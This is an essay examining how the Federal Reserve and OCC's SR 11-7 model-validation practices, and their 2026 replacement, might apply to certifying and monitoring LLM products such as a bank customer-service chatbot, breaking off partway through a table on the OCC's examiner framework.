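# SR 11-7 and the validation of LLM products: does outcomes monitoring catch failures that curated test datasets miss?

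## SR 11-7, certification by test dataset, and the question between them

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was a letter that told US bank supervisors how banks should manage the mathematical models they rely on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly wrote an accompanying 21-page text, which asked banks to have independent people test each model, to compare its outputs with what actually happened, and to write down where nobody should rely on it. On 17 April 2026, supervisors replaced the letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope. No supervisor now requires anyone to apply SR 11-7's method to a chatbot.

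*Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) proposed certifying products built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by scoring them on questions that experts in the field had written and answered. That score describes the product only on the day of the test. SR 11-7 might help fill this gap, because it asked banks to keep checking their models against real results. It is not clear, however, that such monitoring would catch failures the test misses when the product is a chatbot rather than a credit score.

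### Supervisors, guidance and models

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The OCC oversees banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees the remaining state-chartered banks. *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005) notes that a bank effectively chooses its supervisor, since it picks its own charter and decides whether to join the System. The FDIC adopted the 2011 text in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and all three agencies used it from then on.

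SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, which sets out what supervisors expect or regard as good practice. Unlike a regulation, guidance creates no legal obligations, so a bank that departs from it has not, by that alone, broken any law. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) turned this principle into a rule binding the Fed itself. Examiners may point to guidance as an example of sound conduct, but they may not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, and the Fed may not bring an enforcement action on that ground. One advocacy group had objected that banks would take this as room to ignore guidance. Much of SR 11-7's influence presumably came from the examiners who used it, because they had a legal right to inspect the bank and the power to act on unsafe practices.

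What did banks mean by a model? In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a model is a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score is a familiar case: facts about a borrower go in, and an estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay comes out. Another is value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. The agencies allowed expert judgment as an input but wanted a number as the output. A chatbot's paragraph of text fits that definition badly. (An LLM does compute numbers on the way to its text, but the customer receives prose.)

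The agencies' vocabulary applies to LLM products more easily than their definition of a model does. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. Misuse matters as much as error, because a sound score developed on salaried borrowers can still do harm when a bank applies it to self-employed people. Validation checks whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and identifies its limits. If validators find that a model is reliable only under certain conditions, the bank documents those conditions as limits of use. Validators should be capable of effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective, competent people with enough influence to get a model changed.

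Validation under SR 11-7 covered conceptual soundness (the quality of a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing), ongoing monitoring (regular checks after launch that the model is implemented, used and performing as intended) and outcomes analysis (comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes). "Outcomes monitoring" is short for continuous outcomes analysis of live use.

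Back-testing is the form of outcomes analysis that compares forecasts with actual results over a period not used to develop the model. For example, a bank using value-at-risk names a daily loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days, so it should see two or three such days in a trading year of 250. If it sees twelve, the model is probably wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC also considered an easier check, in which developers set some data aside and score the finished model on it. They called this an important part of development but said such results "are not substitutes for back-testing". A hidden test set for a chatbot is similar to that set-aside data. If anything, it is less like real use, because experts write the questions instead of taking them from customers.

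### An LLM product, and why its answers vary

An LLM product is a service that combines a large language model with prompts, retrieved documents, filters and an interface. Suppose a bank puts a customer-service assistant in its app. The bank rents the model from a vendor, and its staff write the prompt, which contains standing instructions such as not to give investment advice. When a customer asks about an overdraft charge, software searches the bank's fee schedule and policy pages and sends the relevant passages to the model with the question. A filter screens the reply before the customer sees it.

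A version change is any change to the model, prompt, retrieved documents, filters or serving system that can alter a product's behaviour. The bank knows about the version changes it makes itself, but others may happen without its knowledge. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists, as one reason LLM outputs shift, providers replacing a model without notice while keeping the same name.

Even with no version change, the assistant can answer the same question differently when asked twice. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the text should be identical every time.

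An LLM often gives different outputs for the same request because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the order of summation depends on the shape of the computation. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, so a request can produce slightly different scores in a batch than alone. When the two leading tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the model then continues from different text.

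*The Token Not Taken* (2026) refines this account with work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't control which batch a question lands in. Engineers can remove the effect with specially written serving software, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce bit-for-bit identical outputs this way, but a certifier can't assume that a given product uses it. A single test run is therefore only one sample of the assistant's possible answers, and the assistant may fail tomorrow on a question it got right today, even if no one has changed it.

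### The certification proposal

Pasfield, of xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, begins by comparing LLM products with human professionals. A therapist needs a licence, knows how to get one, and faces consequences for practising without it. A company that builds an LLM-based mental health coach may fall under existing rules for medical devices, but nobody has clearly established how the company should show that the coach is as proficient as a licensed human. Pasfield sees the same problem wherever an LLM product does work that would normally require a certified expert, and argues that two existing approaches don't solve it.

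One of them is the compute threshold, which imposes legal duties when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) set one, California's vetoed SB 1047 copied it, and the EU AI Act has its own. Pasfield objects that fixed thresholds go out of date as better data, better training methods and distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) get more performance out of less compute. Pasfield also objects that thresholds put the burden on the developers of underlying models, which favours the wealthiest firms and discourages open source. The objection that matters most here is that regulating by compute is like checking a drug's ingredients but not the drug itself. A customer can learn almost nothing about a service from a compute figure, because the prompt, the added data and any fine-tuning shape what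 the model writes.

This argument is persuasive about consumer protection. It is a weaker objection to the thresholds themselves, which were mostly meant to prevent catastrophic or systemic harm, not wrong answers about overdraft fees. Pasfield partly concedes this and would keep adjustable thresholds as a trigger for registration and transparency duties.

The other approach is general evaluation. Public leaderboards and Stanford's HELM average a model's performance over many datasets. Pasfield accepts that a higher average probably goes with better performance in a particular use, but argues that the link becomes less certain the further that use is from the datasets in the average. Pasfield thinks rankings by crowds of volunteers, such as Chatbot Arena, are good enough only for low-risk products. Pasfield also knew of no one who had argued that a model's pass on the bar exam or the US medical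 licensing exam should count as a licence. The paper argues these points without experiments, so it doesn't measure how quickly a general score stops being informative.

What Pasfield wants instead is a separate exam for each use, built on what can be called a curated test set, a fixed collection of questions or cases, chosen and graded by domain experts, on which a product is scored. The paper offers its workflow as an example and deliberately leaves open who would run it. Call that body the certifier, meaning one that tests a product against set criteria and issues, renews or withdraws a certificate. The steps are then roughly these:

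1. Experts, both "internal" and from the industry, write prompts for one specific use.
2. Experts settle how a product should respond to each prompt. Their responses become the ground truth, the correct answer or real result against which an output can be judged. They also help develop a scoring guide, which might be pass/fail or a graded scale. An LLM may share the grading if the certifier finds that acceptable.
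3. The certifier sets a passing standard from the scoring guide, possibly with several tiers.
4. The certifier publishes a training set, so that companies know what to expect, and keeps a test set hidden. It keeps renewing the hidden set so that the questions don't leak into the training of new models.
5. At first, experts grade every submission by hand. Later an automated grader takes over most of the work, and people continue to review some of it as an audit.

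Pasfield would start with the uses that have the most potential benefit to society, and suggests borrowing a list from a 2024 White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The list includes medical diagnosis and the detection of student plagiarism. One product could hold several certificates, such as one as a mental health coach and another as a dietary coach.

The paper is vaguer about who is responsible for the datasets. It doesn't specify which organisation the "internal" experts belong to, though its closing recommendations suggest that regulators would generate and maintain the data. Pasfield admits that this would be laborious and suggests using synthetic data to reduce the work. The paper doesn't specify the number of questions, the passing mark, or how many times the product should answer each question. The last omission is odd, because the paper cites the probabilistic nature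 of these systems as a reason they are hard to regulate.

A company that passes receives official documentation it can use in its marketing and show to users, and it must tell users that an LLM powers the service. Pasfield hopes the certificate will give consumers confidence that their own interactions are "safe and effective". But passing shows only that one version of the product met the standard on one set of prompts when the certifier tested it.

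The paper covers re-certification in a single sentence of its appendix, which leaves the certification process to define when it happens and which system updates might trigger it. Pasfield wants the test datasets to reflect changes in the market and feedback from consumers and business partners. That would improve later certification tests, but it would not show the certifier how an already certified product is performing. The workflow has no step in which the certifier reviews real conversations, complaints or corrections, and no procedure for revoking a certificate.

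Suppose the bank's assistant goes through this process. The certifier recruits people who have run call centres and handled card disputes. They write 1,000 questions with correct answers, the assistant passes, and the bank displays the certificate in its app. Two months later the bank raises its overdraft fee, and someone updates the fee schedule but forgets an old policy page that the assistant also searches. The vendor then replaces the underlying model. Customers also start asking about a payment scam that didn't exist when the experts wrote the questions. Any of these changes could lead the assistant to give wrong answers while the bank still displays the certificate.

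### Two questions, not one

Outcomes monitoring works well for a credit score because the bank eventually learns the ground truth: the borrower either repays or doesn't. A customer to whom the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee may pay what the bank charges and never complain, and in that case no record marks the answer as wrong. The bank then has to rely on a proxy outcome, a signal used when ground truth is missing or late, such as a complaint, a staff correction or an automated grade. The exam's 1,000 questions all have known correct answers, but none of them comes from a customer. The first question is therefore whether monitoring can detect failures that the exam misses, using only the signals available in live use.

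The second question is whether a certifier can obtain that monitoring. SR 11-7 was written for validators who worked for the bank, had access to its results and the authority to challenge its developers, and were backed by federal examiners. A certifier has none of this by default. The bank holds the conversations, which contain customers' private details, and the vendor knows when the model changed. Under Pasfield's workflow, the certifier sees the assistant's answers to the hidden questions and nothing after that. Even if monitoring catches every failure the exam misses, a certifier can't use it without the right to see the results.

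## How validation worked under SR 11-7

Under SR 11-7, a bank validated a model before using it and went on validating it for as long as the model stayed in use. The procedure comes from the joint text that the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011. In 2021 the OCC added a handbook booklet for its examiners, which reproduces much of that text and fills in practical detail. (The OCC (2026) has since rescinded both.)

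A bank that strictly applied the agencies' numerical definition of a model could have excluded its customer-service assistant from the guidance. In a footnote, which the Federal Reserve repeated in its cover letter, the agencies placed "more qualitative approaches" outside the guidance but still wanted "a rigorous control process" for them. Ten years later the OCC listed chatbots among banks' uses of AI and noted that AI outputs are "not always quantitative in nature". It told examiners that controls should match the risk of the job the AI does, whether or not the bank classifies the AI as a model. Supervisors therefore expected rigorous control over an assistant like this one but didn't specify what kind. The obvious candidate is the procedure for models, which fits the assistant well at some steps and poorly at others.

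### Error, misuse and effective challenge

The agencies noted that errors can enter a model through its theory, data or code, or through shortcuts taken to make the calculation manageable. A bank can also misuse a sound model deliberately, for example by applying it to a new product, or unknowingly, because customers or markets have changed.

The assistant makes an error if it quotes last year's overdraft fee. A different problem arises if the bank built and tested it for questions about checking accounts, and customers begin asking whether they should consolidate their debts. The assistant may be working as designed, but the bank is now relying on it for something nobody tested. A test dataset of account questions could catch the wrong fee, but it wouldn't cover the debt advice.

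The agencies relied on effective challenge to find both kinds of problem, and they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they work separately from the developers and when the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. They need the technical skill to analyze a model and knowledge of the business that uses it. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies suggested a record of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. An examiner would have reason to question a team that had approved forty models without changing any of them, although the developers may have built good models.

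Validators generally should not have developed the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The agencies wanted independence "judged by actions and outcomes", so a separate reporting line helped but did not prove it. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviewed their work and added further checks. The OCC's booklet notes that developers and validators often share the same rare skills, so they tend to consult each other, which can make them less independent. This seems likely with LLM products, since a bank may employ only a handful of people who understand them.

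The agencies were more sceptical about challenge from a model's users. Users know the business, but they rarely object to results that favour them, and they may conclude that model risk is low because the results look good. For example, the manager of the bank's call centre might count a one-fifth fall in calls after the assistant's launch as a success, but calls would also fall if customers believed wrong answers.

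### Before first use

How deeply validators examined a model before launch depended on the risk it posed. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until someone fixed them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was supposed to reject it. When validators couldn't do the necessary work before launch, typically because a new model had too little data, the bank had to document the gap, tell users and senior managers, and add controls to compensate.

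If validators found that the assistant misstated the fee on joint accounts in one answer out of ten, the bank could still launch it with a filter that sends every question about joint accounts to staff. The bank would record this limit of use in its model inventory, the firm-wide list the agencies asked each bank to keep. The inventory would also show when validators last examined the model, when they plan to examine it again, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid, which a certifier would want stated on every certificate.

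Enforcing such a limit is easier for a credit model. If validators have approved it for loans up to $50,000, the lending software can refuse to score a larger one. The assistant accepts any sentence a customer types, so the filter has to recognise that "my wife and I went overdrawn" is a question about a joint account. The filter can fail, so validators would have to test it as part of the product. The agencies also asked banks to watch for cases that approach or exceed a model's limits. For the assistant, this would mean counting questions outside its intended scope, which might be one way the bank first notices customers asking about a new payment scam.

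### Conceptual soundness

Validators judged conceptual soundness by reviewing the model's design, the evidence for its assumptions and the data behind it, and by comparing it with alternative approaches. In draft guidance on banks' internal credit ratings, published in the Federal Register (2003), the agencies had framed an earlier version of this step as the question of whether the system could "be expected to work reasonably if it is implemented as designed."

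One tool for answering that question is sensitivity analysis, in which validators make small changes to the inputs and check that the output stays within an expected range. If a borrower's income rises by 1%, the estimated chance of default should fall slightly. If the estimate jumps from 3% to 12%, the model is unstable. Validators may also change several inputs at once, because some problems appear only then. In stress testing, they try a much wider range of inputs, including extreme values, to find where the model stops being reliable.

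Validators can do something similar with the assistant, but they have to decide what counts as a small change. "What's the overdraft fee?" and "How much do you charge if I go below zero?" should get the same figure. Replacing "checking" with "savings" changes only one word but may change the right answer. Someone who knows the bank's products must therefore mark whether the answer should change for each pair of questions. The validators can then count failures as they would in any other test. A stress test might include long, rambling messages, two questions in one, or a customer who insists that a branch employee promised to waive the fee.

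The rest of this step is harder. The OCC acknowledged that complex models, including those that use AI, may not have transparent logic for validators to review. It expected more explanation for some uses than others, and credit decisions were among those needing the most. The bank in the example rents its LLM, so its validators can read the prompt, the retrieved documents and the filter rules, but probably not the training data. They have to rely mostly on testing to validate the LLM itself.

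A curated test set would belong to this part of validation, as evidence about the product's design before launch. It has an advantage over a random sample of past cases because experts can deliberately include rare or awkward situations. If only one customer in 5,000 asks about the account of someone who has died, a random sample of 1,000 questions will probably contain no such case, but an expert can write ten for the test set.

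### Ongoing monitoring

After launch, ongoing monitoring included process verification, or checking that each component worked as designed. Validators confirmed that data inputs remained accurate and complete. They also checked that only approved people could alter the code and that the bank logged every change.

This is the most direct way to catch the policy page that the bank forgot to update when it raised its overdraft fee. A reviewer who compares the assistant's documents with the bank's current fees will find the mistake without waiting for it to harm a customer. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), the bulletin that the 2011 text replaced, warned that bad data can make a model useless even when every other component is free of errors. It added that an otherwise sound validation process will not necessarily reveal bad data, so it called for banks to audit inputs separately.

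Benchmarking compares a model with an alternative model or an outside source of data. The agencies explained in the Federal Register draft that benchmarking is useful because it works before anyone knows the outcome. A bank can have a second rater grade the same borrowers today instead of waiting years to see who defaults. The OCC's booklet describes validators running a "challenger" model alongside the one in production and investigating their disagreements. For the assistant, a second LLM could answer a sample of the same customer questions.

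The agencies cautioned that a benchmark is only another prediction, so disagreement doesn't prove that the bank's model is wrong, and agreement can give "a false degree of comfort". That warning is especially relevant here because if both LLMs read the outdated policy page, they will probably agree on the wrong fee.

Banks were also supposed to analyse overrides, cases where someone uses expert judgment to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. For example, a loan officer overrides a model by approving an applicant it would reject. The agencies treated each override as a sign that the model has a limitation or isn't performing as intended. They wanted banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the results. If overrides were frequent, or if they consistently improved results, the model probably needed revision. Under the 2003 draft, banks that allowed overrides were supposed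 to state in advance how many they would tolerate and to record the reasons, so that they could learn whether overrides improved accuracy.

Whether an LLM product generates overrides depends on how the bank sets it up. If the assistant drafts replies for call-centre staff, every correction is an override by someone who knows the bank's products. If staff change 60 of 1,000 drafts in a week, and a later check finds that they were right in 50 of those, the bank has learned, at almost no extra cost, where the assistant fails. The bank loses these corrections when the assistant answers customers directly. A customer can ignore an answer, but the bank won't see it happen, and most customers don't know enough to correct a plausible mistake about fees.

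The agencies also wanted banks to repeat many of their development tests on a regular schedule after launch. A certifier could do the same by giving the assistant its exam every month, which could well reveal that the vendor had replaced the model. Under SR 11-7, this would be ongoing monitoring but not outcomes analysis, because the questions would still come from experts and not from customers.

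### Outcomes analysis and its delays

In outcomes analysis, the bank first decided what range of results it would accept. If actual outcomes consistently fell outside that range, the bank was supposed to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The agencies asked for several kinds of test because each has weaknesses. For example, a credit score might rank borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest and still underestimate how many will default, an error that a test of ranking alone would miss.

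Banks had to back-test a model over a period that matched its forecast horizon, so a forecast of defaults within twelve months needed twelve months of results. When results fell outside the expected range, validators tried to establish whether the model had left out something important, whether its form was wrong in some other way, or whether chance could account for the gap. The agencies admitted that this analysis was not mechanical and that the answer could be ambiguous. Rare events made the ambiguity worse. At a 2006 workshop, an OCC speaker said that back-testing a credit model has little statistical power because defaults are rare and tend to cluster.

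Because banks couldn't wait years for back-test results, the agencies also asked for early-warning metrics, which measure performance very soon after launch. The OCC's booklet describes comparing the first months of live results with the same number of months from an earlier sample, such as the one used for development. If 1% of borrowers in the development data missed a payment within three months, but 3% of new borrowers did, the bank has reason to investigate long before the year is over. The agencies considered these metrics very important but did not let them replace the full back-test.

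An equivalent for the assistant might be the share of customers who phone the call centre within a day of using it, compared with the share during a pilot. Early missed payments help predict defaults, which the bank will eventually observe. A phone call, however, may mean that the assistant gave a wrong answer or only that the customer prefers talking to a person, and the bank will not observe any later event that shows which it was.

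### Why a holdout sample is not a back-test

The sentence in the 2011 text most relevant to certification rules out holdout samples, the data developers set aside, as a substitute for back-testing. The agencies didn't explain why, but the reasons follow fairly clearly from what each test compares.

In the 2003 draft, the agencies had explained that a holdout sample shows that a model is not "merely a statistical quirk" of the data its developers used. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data as well as real ones, and it will then do badly on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 loans made between 2017 and 2019. It sets aside 20,000 at random, builds its model on the other 80,000, and uses it to predict that 2% of those 20,000 loans will default. If about 2% did, the model has probably found real patterns.

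But the 20,000 borrowers took out their loans in the same years as the 80,000, in the same economy and under the same lending rules. If the bank recorded incomes wrongly, it did so in both groups. Suppose the bank relaxes its income checks in 2020 and 4% of the new borrowers default. Setting aside another 50,000 loans from 2017 to 2019 would not reveal that change, because a larger holdout sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs under the old conditions. Back-testing requires data from a period that the developers did not use, so it can detect what has changed since. The agencies similarly warn elsewhere in the text that if a credit model doesn't reflect changes in underwriting soon enough, the bank may make costly decisions before anyone sees the model's performance deteriorate.

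The OCC's 2000 bulletin used "back testing" and "out-of-sample testing" as names for the same thing, the continual comparison of a model's estimates with actual results. The meaning was clear enough in context, but a holdout sample is also "out of sample" in the ordinary statistical sense, so a bank could have satisfied the wording with data from the development period. The 2011 sentence ruled out that reading. The glossary in the OCC's 2021 booklet then made the term less strict again by defining an "in-sample" form of back-testing that uses the development period, although the body of the booklet repeats the 2011 sentence unchanged.

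A fixed exam for the assistant has the same weakness as the 2017–2019 loans. If the experts wrote their answers before the fee changed, lengthening the exam from 1,000 questions to 10,000 would only measure more precisely how well the assistant knows the old fee. Pasfield's plan to keep renewing the hidden questions would help, but only if the certifier retests the product and someone updates the answers. Even then, the exam can't include the payment scam until the experts have heard of it.

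### When nobody learns the true outcome

Back-testing works only if the bank eventually finds out what happened, and the agencies knew that it sometimes doesn't. Where a bank couldn't use the technique, they wanted it to pay more attention to the model's limits and make sure that senior managers understood them. The OCC's booklet also described an alternative for models that look for money laundering, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity passes through a bank and so there is no total to compare with what the model caught.

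The alternative is to examine cases on both sides of the model's alert threshold. "Above the line", staff review the transactions the model flagged and count how many were false alarms, went on to further review, or led the bank to file a Suspicious Activity Report. "Below the line", they sample transactions the model did not flag and look for any it should have caught. The second sample lets the bank estimate failures it would otherwise not see.

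The method transfers to the assistant better than back-testing does. Conversations that ended in a complaint or a staff correction are above the line, and those that ended quietly, including the one with the customer who paid the wrong fee without protest, are below it. If the bank reads only complaints, it will never find that customer. It might if staff also read a random sample of the quiet conversations and check each answer against the current fee schedule. On questions of fact, staff have an advantage over money-laundering investigators, who often can't be certain whether a transaction was criminal. They don't have that advantage when a customer asks whether a charge is worth disputing, because the reviewer can only offer another opinion.

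Sampling would also let the bank back-test the assistant, using its exam score as the forecast. Suppose the assistant got 960 of the 1,000 exam questions right, an error rate of 4%, and staff then grade 500 conversations drawn at random from live use. If customers' questions were like the exam's, staff should find about 20 wrong answers. Allowing for chance in both samples, anything from about 10 to 30 would be unsurprising. A count of 45 would mean that the exam score no longer reflects how the product performs in use. The bank would have to read the failures to find out whether the fee, the vendor's model or the customers' questions had changed.

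### Changes and vendors

A bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to decide whether it was working and whether the existing checks were enough. The review could end with the bank simply confirming the previous validation. The agencies also thought it good practice to repeat the full validation process at a fixed interval. Between reviews, a bank was supposed to validate any material change before using the changed model, but the agencies did not define "material". In one place, the OCC's booklet quotes the 2011 text with softer wording, under which material changes "likely warrant" validation instead of requiring it.

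The agencies recommended parallel outcomes analysis for adjusted models. The bank runs the original and adjusted models on the same cases and compares both sets of forecasts with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs further work before it replaces the original. This is straightforward for credit scores, at least for applicants who receive a loan, because the bank can later compare both models' scores with the same repayment record.

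A bank could have two versions of the assistant answer the same question, but the customer sees only one answer, so any complaint or follow-up call relates to that one alone. Staff can still grade both answers against the fee schedule, or the bank can give each version to a random half of its customers and compare what follows. Both methods require access to the old version, so neither works if the vendor has already withdrawn the old model. The bank may not even know that it needs to make a comparison. In 2000 the OCC recommended allowing model changes only periodically and after independent approval, partly because a modest change can disguise losses. A bank that rents its LLM can apply that standard to its own prompt, but it can't impose the standard on the vendor unless their contract includes it. The 2021 booklet's questionnaire includes a question about whether a bank is using "the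 most current release" of a vendor's model. That question is sensible for ordinary software, but moving to a newer LLM may invalidate earlier tests.

The agencies applied the same principles to purchased models as to a bank's own, but accepted that vendors keep some components secret. A bank was expected to obtain evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, and a clear statement of the model's limits. The vendor was expected to keep monitoring performance and to disclose the results. If the bank couldn't see the code, it would have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also had to document and justify any customisation, which for the assistant would include the prompt and the choice of documents to search. The bank was also expected to monitor the model using "the bank's own outcomes", because a product that works for the vendor's other clients may fail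 with this bank's customers.

Supervisors gave little weight to a product's reputation. In a 2000 bulletin, the OCC called it a "common misconception" that vendor models need no checking because they have passed the test of the market, and reported that banks with good procedures often found material errors in them. By 2021 many vendors were supplying certificates or validation reports from independent parties. The OCC told banks not to take validation reports at face value, and to understand any limits on the validator's access to the model's processes and code. A bank that bought a certified assistant would therefore still have had to check how the assistant performed with the bank's own fee schedule and customers.

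## What US bank supervisors now say about LLMs

As of December 2026, federal guidance on model risk doesn't cover a bank's chatbot, and no federal bank supervisor has set specific expectations for how a bank should test or monitor one. Examiners may still ask about it. State examiners have had a playbook for doing so since September, and OCC examiners have had a written framework since November. The bank also remains responsible for unsafe practices and legal violations, whatever software it uses.

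### What changed between the 2011 and 2026 texts

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued SR 26-2, which the OCC sent to the banks it supervises as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21 in 2011. The OCC withdrew its handbook booklet at the same time, which removed a lot of practical detail, including the advice to sample transactions that a money-laundering detection model had not flagged.

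The agencies narrowed the definition of a model. They added the word "complex", dropped "mathematical" from the kinds of theory a model may apply, and excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The output must still be a quantitative estimate. They also narrowed model risk to "adverse financial consequences", where the 2011 definition did not include the word "financial". A wrong answer about a fee may therefore not count as model risk if the customer loses no money.

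A bank's size now matters more in determining whether the guidance is relevant to it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank generally falls outside the guidance unless it relies on many complex models or does business that a community bank normally wouldn't.

Supervisors no longer call for an annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose, the available data and the "frequency and scope of model changes". In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require annual model validation. Dropping the fixed interval may do little harm for a credit-scoring model that stays the same for three years. But a yearly check was already too rare for an assistant whose vendor can replace the LLM in any month, and a bank that took the criterion on model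 changes seriously would validate such an assistant more often than before.

The agencies also made it easier for banks to use a model before validating it. In 2011, the usual reason for the delay was that a new model had too little data. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as its example, which a bank could presumably claim whenever a competitor launched a similar product. When validation is delayed, sound practice still includes telling the people affected about the model's limits and adding controls, such as restrictions on its use.

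The current text keeps effective challenge almost unchanged from 2011, with the same emphasis on expertise, objectivity and the influence to get a model changed. But its passages on monitoring and outcomes analysis no longer mention overrides, early-warning metrics or running an old and a new version side by side. These omissions make it less useful for validating an LLM product, because overrides, in the form of staff corrections, and side-by-side comparisons are among the parts of the 2011 method that transfer best.

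Finally, the agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The Federal Reserve had bound itself to roughly that principle in 2021, so the sentence mainly makes it more visible to bankers. A footnote preserves an exception, which the law firm Davis Polk calls a backstop, for violations of law and for "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

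Examiners can still act on unsafe practices, but the OCC has made it harder for them to call something unsafe. According to *FinReg Focus*, a digest from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, the OCC's revised manuals require examiners' formal findings to meet a regulatory standard, reflect financial risk and rest on objective facts. Failure to meet the agency's safety and soundness standards no longer counts, by itself, as a violation of law for enforcement purposes. The OCC keeps its underlying powers. But if a bank never compares its credit score with actual defaults, an examiner can't criticise it for ignoring the guidance and would have to show that the neglect was unsafe or broke a law. That seems feasible if the bank is losing millions on bad loans, but it would be harder if an LLM assistant had been misquoting a $35 fee.

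### Development testing as outcomes analysis

The new text omits the 2011 sentence saying that holdout results do not count as a back-test. The agencies still define outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". However, they now list "testing conducted during model development" as one form of it, along with monitoring reports and back-testing, and let the bank choose among them.

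For a credit model, this is a real loosening, but it has some justification. Loans in a holdout sample have already ended in repayment or default, so testing on them compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, though only under past conditions. The agencies also mention out-of-time testing, in which developers test a model on data from a different period than the one they built it on. If that period is later, the test works much like a back-test, at least up to launch. Ongoing monitoring remains a separate part of validation, so a bank that follows the whole text will still check live performance, but a bank that wants to do as little as possible can now cite the text to justify doing so.

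An exam written by experts involves no real-world outcomes, so a chatbot's exam score doesn't meet the agencies' definition of "outcomes analysis", though a company selling a certified chatbot might cite the same wording to claim that it does. A certifier that wants to use banking terms would still do better to take this part from the 2011 guidance, in which the agencies distinguished testing from back-testing.

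### The exclusion and the missing request for information

In footnote 3, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Generative AI produces content such as text or images, and agentic AI takes actions such as moving money or changing a customer's address. The same footnote keeps every other kind of AI in scope, so the guidance treats a machine-learning model that predicts defaults the same as an older statistical one.

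A single product could have parts on both sides of that boundary. The LLM in the bank's assistant is out of scope, but the filter that sends questions about joint accounts to staff might be in scope if it is a conventional classifier that computes the probability that a question concerns a joint account. The agencies don't discuss mixed products. A validator who took the footnote literally could examine the filter and ignore the text that customers read.

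Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for whatever the document leaves out, including LLMs. The agencies' 2011 footnote on qualitative approaches also left banks to work out what the controls should be, but its tone was different because it called for a "rigorous" control process rather than an "appropriate" one.

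In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such requests invite public comment and often come before new guidance. More than seven months later, the agencies do not appear to have issued this one. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), dated 13 November, concerns a separate proposal on how banks manage vendors, which matters to banks that rent their LLMs.

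### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), released on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, is the closest thing to a federal account of how to examine a bank's LLM product. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and applies it to everything previously called artificial intelligence, including a chatbot that quotes overdraft fees, and to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The title is misleading because the term usually means a machine far more capable than people. The agency drafted the framework with AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

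The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and creates no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Still, Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that banks typically comply with guidance of this kind, although it doesn't bind them as a rule would.

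The OCC tells examiners to treat AI as something that can add to or change the risks a bank already manages, such as operational or credit risk, rather than as a separate risk category. The strength of the controls should depend on the harm a failure could do, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

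The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the bank's assistant.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | May it refund a fee, or only explain one? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for purpose | What could a customer lose through a wrong answer? |
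| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does the filter catch questions about joint accounts? |
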